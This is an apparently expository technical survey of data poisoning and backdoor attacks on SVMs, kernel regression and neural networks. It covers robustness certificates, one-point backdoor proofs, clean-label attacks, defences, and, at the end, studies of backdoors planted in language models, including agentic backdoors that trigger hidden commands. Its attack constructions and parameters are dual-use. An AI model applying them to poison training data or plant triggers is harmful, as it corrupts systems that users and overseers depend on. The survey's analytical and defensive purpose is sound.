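The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much a small change in each weight changes the network's output for x. Two inputs are therefore similar under this kernel if adjusting the weights to raise the output for one also raises it for the other. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, the gradient is x, so the kernel is the ordinary dot product.

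In a wide network, training needs to change each weight only a little, so the gradients stay close to their starting values. In the limit of infinite width, a network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer makes the same predictions as an SVM without a bias term that uses this kernel. With high probability, the difference between the network's output and the SVM's shrinks roughly like ln h/√h as the width h grows. But Sabanayagam and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out the constants in this bound, so one can't calculate how wide a particular network must be for the difference to be small enough. A certificate that is exact for the SVM is only approximate for a real network, because its width is finite.

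### Label flips: LabelCert

The program can handle a few hundred labels at most, so Sabanayagam and colleagues tested it on tasks where labels are scarce. One data set, Cora-ML, is a network of scientific papers linked by citations. They used the 1,245 papers in its two largest classes, with labels for only 20 of them. Graph neural networks classify each paper by combining its features with those of the papers linked to it.

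For 79.1% of test papers, the best graph network's prediction was correct and provably stayed correct with one flipped label. The share was 52.8% for the worst graph network and 22.7% for a network that ignored the links. With four flips, no model had any certified predictions.

In these figures, the adversary can choose different flips for each test paper. A real adversary poisons the training set once, so LabelCert can also compute the largest number of predictions that one set of flips can change. The table shows, for a standard graph network, the share of 50 test papers whose predictions do not change under the worst set of flips, averaged over five random splits.

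| Flips among 20 labels | Predictions that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% |
| 2 | 55.6% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 43.6% |
| 5 | 43.6% |
| 6 | 41.6% |
| 10 | 8.4% |

With four flips, the adversary can change any single prediction, but no more than about 56% of them at once. That share hardly grows between three and six flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other data sets and do not know the cause.

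A single flip did far more damage on Citeseer, another citation network, which has six classes with 20 labelled papers in each. The standard graph network classified 66% of the test papers correctly, but only 10.7% were both correct and safe from one flip among the 120 labels, and none were safe from two flips.

Certifying one prediction took seconds to minutes with two classes and up to half an hour with six. The program for a whole test set took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days. Sabanayagam and colleagues say that trying every combination of flipped labels is infeasible beyond one or two flips. That seems too pessimistic for 20 labels, where a computer could retrain an SVM for each of the 21,700 combinations of up to five flips. The program has a clearer advantage with more labels.

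### Changed features: QPCert

An adversary who changes features is harder to handle. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) develops a certificate called QPCert for this case. The labels stay fixed, but the adversary can shift the features of some training points by at most δ. This changes the kernel values, so the conditions now contain products of a weight and a kernel value. Because both can vary continuously, no set of linear inequalities can represent these products exactly.

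QPCert uses a range instead. If every feature of one input can move by at most 0.1, its dot product with the fixed input (3, −1) can change by at most 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. Suppose this puts a kernel value between 0.8 and 1.6. With a weight of 0.5, the program allows the product to take any value between 0.4 and 0.8. But it lets every product vary separately, whereas shifting a real point changes all its kernel values together. The program therefore includes some poisonings that no adversary could carry out. If it finds no way to change the prediction, the prediction is safe, but if it finds one, the prediction may still be safe.

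In the experiments on Cora-ML and a network of Wikipedia articles, again with two classes and 20 labels, QPCert certified some predictions even when the adversary could slightly shift every labelled example. A certificate that allows unlimited changes could not certify any prediction in this case, since an adversary who can rewrite all the training data can produce any prediction. The graph networks again had higher certified accuracy than a network that ignored the links. Gosch and colleagues also attacked the same classifiers to see how much the certificate understated their robustness. The gap between the certificate and the attacks was small for small shifts and larger for large ones. This makes differences between networks hard to interpret, since one network may have a higher certified rate only because QPCert's ranges are tighter for it.

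Neither method covers the 2012 attack, in which the adversary inserted a new point. LabelCert requires all the kernel values in advance, and QPCert requires approximate ones, but an inserted point could have very different values.

### When sorting the labels is enough

Strong regularisation makes the label-flip problem much easier. When C is small enough, every weight equals C whatever the labels are, and the SVM becomes the kernel mean classifier from an earlier section:

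f(x) = C Σ y_i k(x_i, x)

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to avoid the inner training problem. It requires that, for every training point i, C times the sum of |k(x_i, x_j)| over all training points j is at most 1. This condition depends on the actual kernel values, so it can be easier to meet than the general limit on C of 1/(nκ²). With 1,000 points and an RBF kernel, the general limit is 0.001. If no point's similarities add up to more than 50, C can be as high as 0.02.

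The score has one term for each of the n training labels. Suppose the clean prediction is positive; if it is negative, the same argument holds with all the signs reversed. Flipping a label changes the sign of its term, so flipping a term with value a lowers the sum by 2a. The adversary should flip the largest terms first, since no other set of the same size lowers the sum by more. The minimum number of flips that changes the prediction can be found by sorting the terms and adding them up from the largest until the total exceeds half the original sum. This takes a number of steps proportional to n log n.

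For example, suppose the terms are 5, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, leaving out the common factor C. Their sum is 8. Flipping the 5 lowers the sum by 10, to −2, so one flip changes the prediction. With ten terms of 1 instead, the sum is 10. Five flips reduce it to 0, a tie, and a sixth makes it −2. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do not count a tie as a changed prediction, so their certificate is five flips. LabelCert counts ties, so its certificate would be four. Although the two sums are similar, the second prediction survives more flips because its support is spread equally over ten labels instead of depending heavily on one.

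Under a narrow RBF kernel, only the few training points nearest to the test input have large terms, so flipping a few labels can change the prediction. A wider kernel spreads the support over more points, but it may also blur real differences between the classes.

The formula also gives a limit for inserted points, which the paper does not discuss. Under an RBF kernel, the term that an inserted point adds can lower the sum by at most 1, half as much as the most harmful flip. If C still meets the condition after the insertions, a prediction with a sum of 10 survives any ten inserted points.

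With more than two classes, each class has its own sum of the kernel values of the training points with that label, and the class with the largest sum is predicted. For each other class, one calculates how many flips it needs to overtake the predicted class, then takes the smallest of these numbers. Each comparison can ignore the remaining classes, because if one of them takes the lead first, the prediction has already changed. Finding the number of flips that produce one particular class is much harder, since that class needs a larger sum than all the others. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds for this number instead.

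Sorting also works for kernel regression, which fits the labels by minimising the squared error plus a penalty. Its score is always a sum of the labels multiplied by coefficients that depend only on the inputs, so C does not have to be small. But finding the coefficients requires calculations with the kernel values for every pair of training points, and this takes a lot of computation for large data sets.

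### What the certificate costs and how far it reaches

On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, the method certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. An earlier certificate based on a partition ensemble could not certify any against more than 500. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that a small C can reduce accuracy on clean data, but report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained competitive. How small C must be depends on the scale of the kernel values. With the features they used for MNIST, the condition still held for C around 100.

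The neural networks in these experiments were simple. For CIFAR-10, a separate network first turned each photograph into a list of features. The certified network had one hidden layer and no non-linear step, so its output was a linear function of those features. The feature network was trained on images without labels, so label flips could not affect it. But an adversary who could alter the images might corrupt the features, and the certificate would not cover that.

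### Certificates for partition ensembles

An ensemble that trains each voter on a separate part of the data has a certificate against label flips, because each flip can affect only one vote. The certificate is calculated as if one flip were enough to change any vote, which is often too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many flips each voter withstands, then find the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's prediction.

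Suppose five classifiers vote 4 to 1. The adversary has to change two votes, so the older certificate guarantees only that the prediction survives one flip. If the four classifiers in the majority need 6, 9, 12 and 20 flips to change their votes, the smallest successful attack takes 6 + 9 = 15 flips, and the prediction survives 14. With more than two classes, the adversary can also move a vote from the winning class to a third class, which narrows the lead by one instead of two. Finding the attack with the fewest flips is then a version of the knapsack problem, small enough to solve quickly. The number of flips for each class is known only within bounds, so the ensemble's certificate also has an upper and a lower bound, which were nearly the same in the experiments.

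The new results show that using very many parts can make an ensemble less robust. The earlier certificate had encouraged this, since more voters can produce a larger majority. For strongly regularised kernel regression, the table gives the number of flips that predictions survive on at least half of the correctly classified test images.

| Data | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 flips (10 parts) | 173 flips (1,000 parts) |
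| MNIST | 356 flips (12 parts) | 82 flips (1,200 parts) |

With 1,000 parts, each classifier has only 50 CIFAR-10 images, and a single flip can often change its vote, whereas with 10 parts each has 5,000 images and can withstand many flips. When regularisation was weak, however, even classifiers with plenty of data were fragile, and using more parts made the ensemble more robust. For SVMs with a small C, the number of parts made little difference on CIFAR-10, while on MNIST robustness fell sharply at first and then levelled off.

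A single classifier trained on all the data often did better than any ensemble of the same kind. In telling 1s from 7s, a single kernel regression model had a certified accuracy of about 80% at the number of flips where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. This fits the role of regularisation in earlier sections, since splitting the data helps when one bad label can ruin a classifier but gains little if strong regularisation already limits each label's effect. However, the comparison covers only label flips. Partitioning also has a guarantee against arbitrary inserted points, which these single classifiers lack.

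### Could any linear classifier change the prediction?

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider instead an adversary who knows only that the victim will use a linear classifier. They define robustness as the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test input the class the adversary wants. This equals the fewest errors that any linear classifier giving the test input that class makes on the clean training labels.

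They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. The proof starts from a known NP-complete problem called vertex cover: given a network, choose as few nodes as possible so that every link has at least one chosen end. It translates the network into training data with one feature per node and one extra feature:

1. Each node becomes a negative point with a 1 in its own feature.
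2. Each link becomes a positive point with a 1 in the features of both its ends and in the extra feature.
3. The test input has a 1 only in the extra feature, and the adversary wants it to be negative.

Without a bias term, the weight of the extra feature must be negative to produce the desired prediction. A link's point can then be positive only if at least one of its ends has a positive weight, which requires flipping that node's label. The flipped nodes must therefore cover every link. Flipping a link's own label instead also takes one flip, so it doesn't reduce the total. Three nodes that are all linked to one another require two flips.

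The printed proof does not account for the bias. If every weight is 1 and b = −1.5, the classifier fits all the labels and classifies the test input as negative without any flips. The theorem still holds, because adding enough positive points with all features at zero repairs the proof. Fitting those points requires a bias of at least zero.

Since the exact number is hard to find, Gupta and colleagues calculate bounds. For the lower bound, they split the training data into parts, solve a mixed-integer program for each and add up the results. The sum is a lower bound because no classifier can make fewer errors on a part than the best classifier for that part. For the upper bound, they add more copies of the test input, all with the desired label, than there are training points. They then train a linear classifier and count its errors on the original labels. The table shows six of their 15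 data sets, with averages over all test inputs.

| Data set | Training points | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-written digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 0.8% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 2.9% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 3.2% |
| Clothing, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 12.9% |
| Emotions in text | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 18.4% |
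| Loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 31.7% |

The paper's introduction says that average robustness can be as low as 3%, but the lowest average upper bound in its results is about 1%, for the digits. In one case, changing the labels of two training images from 0 to 4 was enough to make a linear classifier misclassify another 0 as a 4. The paper describes this as two labels out of thousands, although it lists only 1,404 training points for the task.

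The bounds are often far apart. The lower bound is close to zero for the clothing images partly because each image has 784 features, and a linear classifier can usually fit any labels when a part of the data has fewer images than features.

For the same reason, these numbers don't show how robust an SVM is. With the 100 training images of the 2012 experiment, the robustness by this definition is almost certainly zero for any test image, but an SVM trained on them still classifies most test images correctly.

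The flips that permit a bad classifier may even move an SVM's boundary away from that classifier's. In the six-point example from the first section, the SVM's boundary is at 0, so it classifies a test input at 0.1 as positive. An adversary who wants that input classified as negative needs only one flip by this definition. If the negative point at 0.4 is relabeled positive, a boundary at 0.15 fits all the labels and makes the test input negative. But an SVM trained on the new labels with C = 1 has its boundary somewhere between −0.63 and −0.43, which is further from 0.15 than before.

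In their own tests, Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels they had found and retrained a linear classifier. On some data sets, such as film reviews and tweets, where the upper bounds were at least 16% of the labels, the retrained classifier gave the desired prediction for nearly all test inputs. On the pen-written digits, where the bound was lowest, it gave the desired prediction for only 17% of test inputs.

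## Can one point plant a hidden trigger, and does this extend to neural networks?

In a backdoor attack, the adversary tampers with test inputs as well as training data, which makes it easier for one poisoned point to succeed. To raise the error on ordinary inputs, the point has to tilt the boundary in a direction in which those inputs vary. A hidden trigger can use a direction in which they hardly vary, because the attacker later shifts test inputs in that direction by adding the trigger. Clean training points have almost no component in that direction, so they don't counteract the tilt, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same.

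### A direction that clean data leave unused

The earlier example, with clean points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a positive poisoned point at (0, r), becomes a backdoor with one change. There, the poisoned point raised the test error because the test inputs varied in the second coordinate. Suppose instead that this coordinate is 0 in every ordinary input, like a pixel at the edge of an image that is always black. The second weight then never affects an ordinary score, and the error stays at zero. But with C = 1, r = 1 and no free bias, the solution is still w = (1, 1), so an attacker can change a negative input's score from −1 to 1 by setting its second coordinate to 2.

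The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. If no clean input has a component in the direction of the poisoned point, the training problem splits into two separate ones:

[½‖u‖² + C × (hinge loss of the clean points)] + [½v² + C·max(0, 1 − rv)]

Here v is the component of w along the poisoned point, u is the rest of w, and r is the point's length. The poisoned point affects only the second bracket, so u is the same as in the clean classifier. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses this to prove that the clean and poisoned classifiers make identical predictions on ordinary inputs. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues also checked this by adding a feature that was zero in all the clean data, and the two classifiers' predictions on 100 random test inputs agreed to two decimal places. A free bias would appear in both brackets, so the poisoned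 point could shift the boundary for ordinary inputs too.

### How long must the poisoned point be?

Because an attacker may not know of an unused direction, the main theorem of Peinemann and colleagues uses a random one, which in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given input. The attacker needs to know the learning algorithm, the number of training points n, the constant C, the greatest length R of a clean input, and a limit B on the size of the classifier's scores, but does not need to see any training examples. Earlier proofs that one point can plant a backdoor assumed the attacker knew all the clean data or their exact distribution.

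Let τ be the largest cosine of the angle between the poisoned point and any clean training point, ignoring the sign. It measures their overlap and is 0 when they are all at right angles. The proof compares the forces on w along the poisoned point's direction. Suppose that after training the point still has a score below 1:

1. The poisoned point pulls w in its own direction with a force of Cr.
2. The penalty pulls back with a force of less than 1/r, because the component of w in this direction is the point's score divided by r.
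3. Each clean point pulls back with a force of at most CτR, which makes at most CnτR for all of them.

If Cr is larger than 1/r + CnτR, these forces cannot balance, so the score must be at least 1 after all. Solving for r gives the required length:

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds B times the poisoned point to a test input. This raises the input's score by at least B. Since no ordinary input scores below −B, the new score is never negative, and the classifier always predicts the attacker's class.

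The required length grows with n and with the overlap τ. The table gives the length for inputs with 784 features, C = 1 and R = 10. It uses a τ large enough to hold for a random direction with 99% probability.

| Clean points n | Overlap τ | Required length, as a multiple of R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 160 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 1,700 |

No image is that long, since even a completely white one has a length of only 28. A random direction also has negative entries, which pixels cannot have. So for image data, the theorem does not produce a point that an adversary could insert. The required length is so large because the third step assumes that every clean point counteracts the poisoned one as strongly as possible. In practice, the clean points' effects in a random direction largely cancel, and points outside the margin have no effect.

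With no overlap, τ is 0 and the requirement drops to r > 1/√C. The point at (0, r) tilted the boundary most when r was 1/√C. If C is fixed, the required length no longer depends on the number of clean points, but if λ is fixed, it grows in proportion to √n.

A limit on the length of inputs would restrict both the poisoned point and the trigger. If neither can be longer than 1, the earlier limit on how far w can move means that one poisoned point can change the trigger's effect on a score by at most C. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 points, C is 0.01, which is too small to matter for most inputs.

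### Tests on real data

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on five classification and two regression data sets, with 1,000 to 50,000 training points and ten random splits of each. The classification tasks included recognising spam and phishing websites, telling odd digits from even ones, and telling vehicles from animals in photographs. On every classification task, one poisoned point made the classifier give the attacker's label to every test input that carried the trigger. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed about the same, with a modest drop in some cases.

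The poisoned points were much shorter than the theorem requires. On both the spam data and the photographs, the poisoned point was no longer than the longest clean input. The trigger also stayed within that length for spam, but it was about four times that length for the photographs. A photograph with the trigger added is therefore a vector at least three times as long as any genuine photograph, and a simple length check on test inputs would catch it.

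The paper also gives a general limit on the harm to ordinary predictions for directions that clean data do use. The poisoned classifier's risk on clean data is at most n/(n − 1) times its risk on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. With 100 points, the factor is 1.01. This inequality holds for any classifier, because nearly all of the mixture is clean data. It doesn't rule out the kind of damage that one point did in 2012, since a badly damaged classifier has a high risk on both clean data and the mixture. Only the experiments show that this attack preserves ordinary accuracy.

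Peinemann and colleagues state that they did not study whether a defender could detect the poisoned point. This is a serious gap, because the point mainly has to be long and differ from the clean data. A filter that discards points far from the centre of their class would remove one that is 14 times as long as any clean input. If the poisoned point lies in a direction that the clean data doesn't use, it would be the only training example with a non-zero value there, so a defender who checked could easily find it. They suggest that text and video might offer many random directions that still look reasonable, but leave this to future work.

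### The extension to ReLU networks

A ReLU network passes its input through several layers, each of which multiplies what it receives by a table of weights and replaces negative results with zero. Peinemann and colleagues prove that one long point in a random direction can plant a backdoor in such a network too. Their proof works because a wide layer with random weights roughly preserves the lengths of inputs and the angles between them. A poisoned point that overlaps little with the clean data at the start therefore still overlaps little enough in later layers for the argument about forces to apply.

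The proof assumes that the network has no bias terms, uses the squared loss and trains in infinitely small steps. The layers must be very wide, and the weights must stay close to their random starting values during training. Under these conditions, a network behaves like a kernel method with the neural tangent kernel. The formula for the required width contains an unspecified constant, so one can't check whether a particular network is wide enough.

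The absence of bias terms also makes the trigger work, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. If the network gives the poisoned point a clearly positive score, a large enough multiple of that point outweighs any test input the attacker adds it to. The attacker must also know how quickly the output changes near the poisoned point. In the experiments, networks with three or five hidden layers learned the backdoor from one point, although they were much narrower than the theory seems to require.

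### When a stronger trigger helps the defender

In the theorem, the attacker can make the trigger at test time as large as necessary. Real triggers, such as a sticker on a road sign, often have a fixed size. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for data with about as many features as training points. The adversary takes a fraction of the negative training examples, adds a trigger of strength α to each and changes their labels to positive. The trigger at test time stays the same whatever α is.

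They prove that the attack works best at some moderate α and gets weaker beyond it. The example with the point at (0, r) shows why. Once r exceeds 1/√C, increasing it further lets the point reach the margin with a smaller weight on the second coordinate, so a trigger of fixed size has less effect. With squared loss instead of hinge loss, the weight is Cr/(1 + Cr²), which also peaks at r = 1/√C. Flynn and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for squared loss and prove that logistic loss also produces a peak.

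Accuracy on ordinary inputs rises with α. When the trigger is weak, the poisoned examples act much like ordinary negative examples with false labels and pull the boundary the wrong way. A strong trigger lets the classifier fit them using the trigger alone, so the rest of w returns towards the clean solution. The trigger does the most damage when it lies in the direction in which the clean data vary least.

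Both effects also appeared in a deep network trained on two classes of photographs, where the trigger was a small square in the corner and 5% of the training data was poisoned. The theory also concerns a fixed fraction of poisoned examples, not a single one. It supports the general argument about low-variance directions, but it does not show how often one point succeeds.

### Resisting poison and fitting data

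A learner can resist a trigger by becoming less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses this defence for kernel regression with squared loss. Suppose the adversary inserts m nearly identical poisoned points, the kernel gives identical inputs a similarity of 1, and the clean data have little influence near the trigger. The score of an input with the trigger then changes by about

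m / (λn + m)

With λ = 0.01 and 100 training points, one poisoned point changes the score by 0.5. With 10,000 training points, one poisoned point changes the score by only 0.01, and changing it by 0.5 takes 100 poisoned points.

Some detection methods look for directions in which a small change to the input affects the loss unusually strongly. Granziol shows that these methods can miss a backdoor under an RBF kernel. If an input with the trigger is almost identical to the poisoned points, as measured by the kernel, its score is near a peak, where small changes to the input barely affect it. The backdoor then has its full effect but produces almost none of the sensitivity these methods look for. This problem does not arise with a linear kernel.

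The proposed defence penalises the sensitivity of the loss to the input. For a linear classifier, this is the same as strengthening ordinary regularisation. For kernel regression, Granziol proves that this penalty always makes the classifier fit the training data less closely. The table shows the effect on a deep network trained on photographs, 2% of them poisoned, after 90 and 450 passes through the training set.

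| Penalty strength | Accuracy (90 passes) | Trigger success (90 passes) | Accuracy (450 passes) | Trigger success (450 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

With 90 passes, the strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by almost six points compared with the weakest. Longer training recovered much of the accuracy but also restored most of the backdoor. The paper's conclusion calls networks trained with this defence "immune to data poisoning", which is too strong given these figures. The proof of a trade-off covers only this type of penalty, so another defence might reduce accuracy less.

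### Retraining only the last layer

Many practitioners take a network that someone else trained on a large image collection, keep its layers fixed and train only a new last layer for their own task. The fixed layers turn each image into a list of features, and the last layer is a linear classifier on those features. The theory of linear classifiers therefore applies directly, as does the danger of training on a small set with many features.

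Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, attacked such a classifier, trained on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they tried to flip the prediction by making an invisible change to one training image while keeping its label. They found the change with the influence function, a method they describe as mathematically equivalent to the gradient attack of 2012. Changing one training image flipped 335 of the 591 predictions, or 57%. Changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one.

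The pixels barely changed, but in feature space the altered image moved about as far as a typical training image lies from the centre of its class. Koh and Liang note that a defender might therefore detect the attack by examining the features. They also found that the attack moved the image in a direction along which the training data varied little, causing the classifier to overfit in that direction. They expected attacks to become harder with more training examples.

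Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used the same network and task but added an image instead of altering one. To make the classifier mistake a certain fish for a dog, they changed a picture of a dog so that its features nearly matched those of the fish, but a person would still label it a dog. The classifier has to label this image "dog", so it gives the same label to the fish, which has almost the same position in feature space.

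Shafahi and colleagues repeated the attack for 1,099 target images, and it succeeded every time. Average test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, although the decision boundary turned by 23° on average. The classifier had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit practically any set of labels, including the one on the poisoned image. The researchers say a 100% success rate is not generally possible and attribute theirs to this surplus of weights.

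These attacks are targeted, so they need no trigger. But the attacker must make a separate poisoned image for each target, and know that target and the network that computes the features.

### Gradient descent and the maximum margin

The last layer in these experiments is closer to logistic regression than to an SVM. Logistic regression gives every training point some influence, but this may not dilute the effect of a single image. Soudry and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss without regularisation tends towards the boundary of the hard-margin SVM. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

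On separable data, the logistic loss never reaches zero, so the model's weights keep growing. A point with a large signed score m pulls on the boundary with a strength of about e^−m. If one point has a score of 1 and another has a score of 2, the first pulls about twice as hard. After the weights have grown tenfold, the scores are 10 and 20, and the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard. In the long run, only the points nearest the boundary matter, and, as in a hard-margin SVM, the weight given to a single point has no upper limit.

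This tendency takes effect slowly, because the length of the weight vector grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Stopping early therefore works somewhat like regularisation, but it would not have helped much against the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, in which most of the turn happened during the first pass through the data. They also used a variant of gradient descent that the theorem does not cover. The theorem helps explain why a single point can influence a last layer so much, but it applies to a linear classifier with fixed features, not a whole network whose features change during training.

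### Training all the layers

A single poisoned image is much less effective when training can change all the layers. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a smaller network, starting from pretrained weights. The earlier layers changed so that the poisoned image moved back among the other images of its own class, away from the target, while the final boundary hardly turned. The network could then fit the poisoned image's correct label without misclassifying the target. In this setting, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded in at most 60% of cases.

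Neural networks were hard to poison partly because of the attack methods available. According to *MetaPoison* (2020), a 2017 study concluded that neural networks resisted poisoning better than other learners, because the classical methods did not work on them. *MetaPoison* introduced a better way to approximate how poisoned images affect training, and was the first to poison networks trained from scratch without mislabeling any image.

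### Language models

Large language models learn to predict text from a very large number of documents. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents can harm a model despite the size of its training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

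The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. This also held when the researchers fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller data set) with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

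Kernel regression offers a possible comparison. With C = 1/(λn), m poisoned points change the score by Cm/(1 + Cm), which depends on their number if C is fixed and on their share of the data if λ is fixed. The language models behaved like the fixed-C case, which makes sense if clean text almost never contains the trigger and so does not counteract it. This is only an analogy, since training a language model is not a convex problem and has no direct counterpart to C. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models also learn from fewer examples, and that a model may need a certain number of training steps on poisoned data.

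*SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, but planting the backdoor took more poisoned examples. The backdoor was meant to make the model issue hidden commands to other software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more.

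The 2025 experiments left open whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that it can, and that the backdoor became more effective as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They tried to plant a harmful action in a model that operates a computer, which is harder than planting gibberish. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Evidently, no fixed number of documents is enough in every case, and none of these studies planted a backdoor with just one.

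Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a model may fail to learn a backdoor from poisoned examples alone but learn it reliably when those examples are mixed with clean ones that have the same task and format. They explain that the clean examples help the model identify which feature of the poisoned ones is the trigger.

A linear classifier can show the same effect. Suppose every input has a 1 in the first coordinate, and the trigger is a 1 in the second. If the training set contains only the poisoned point (1, 1) with the label +1, a hard-margin SVM without a bias has weights w = (0.5, 0.5), so it classifies every input as positive, with or without the trigger. Adding the clean point (1, 0) with the label −1 changes the weights to w = (−1, 2), and the SVM then classifies only inputs with the trigger as positive.
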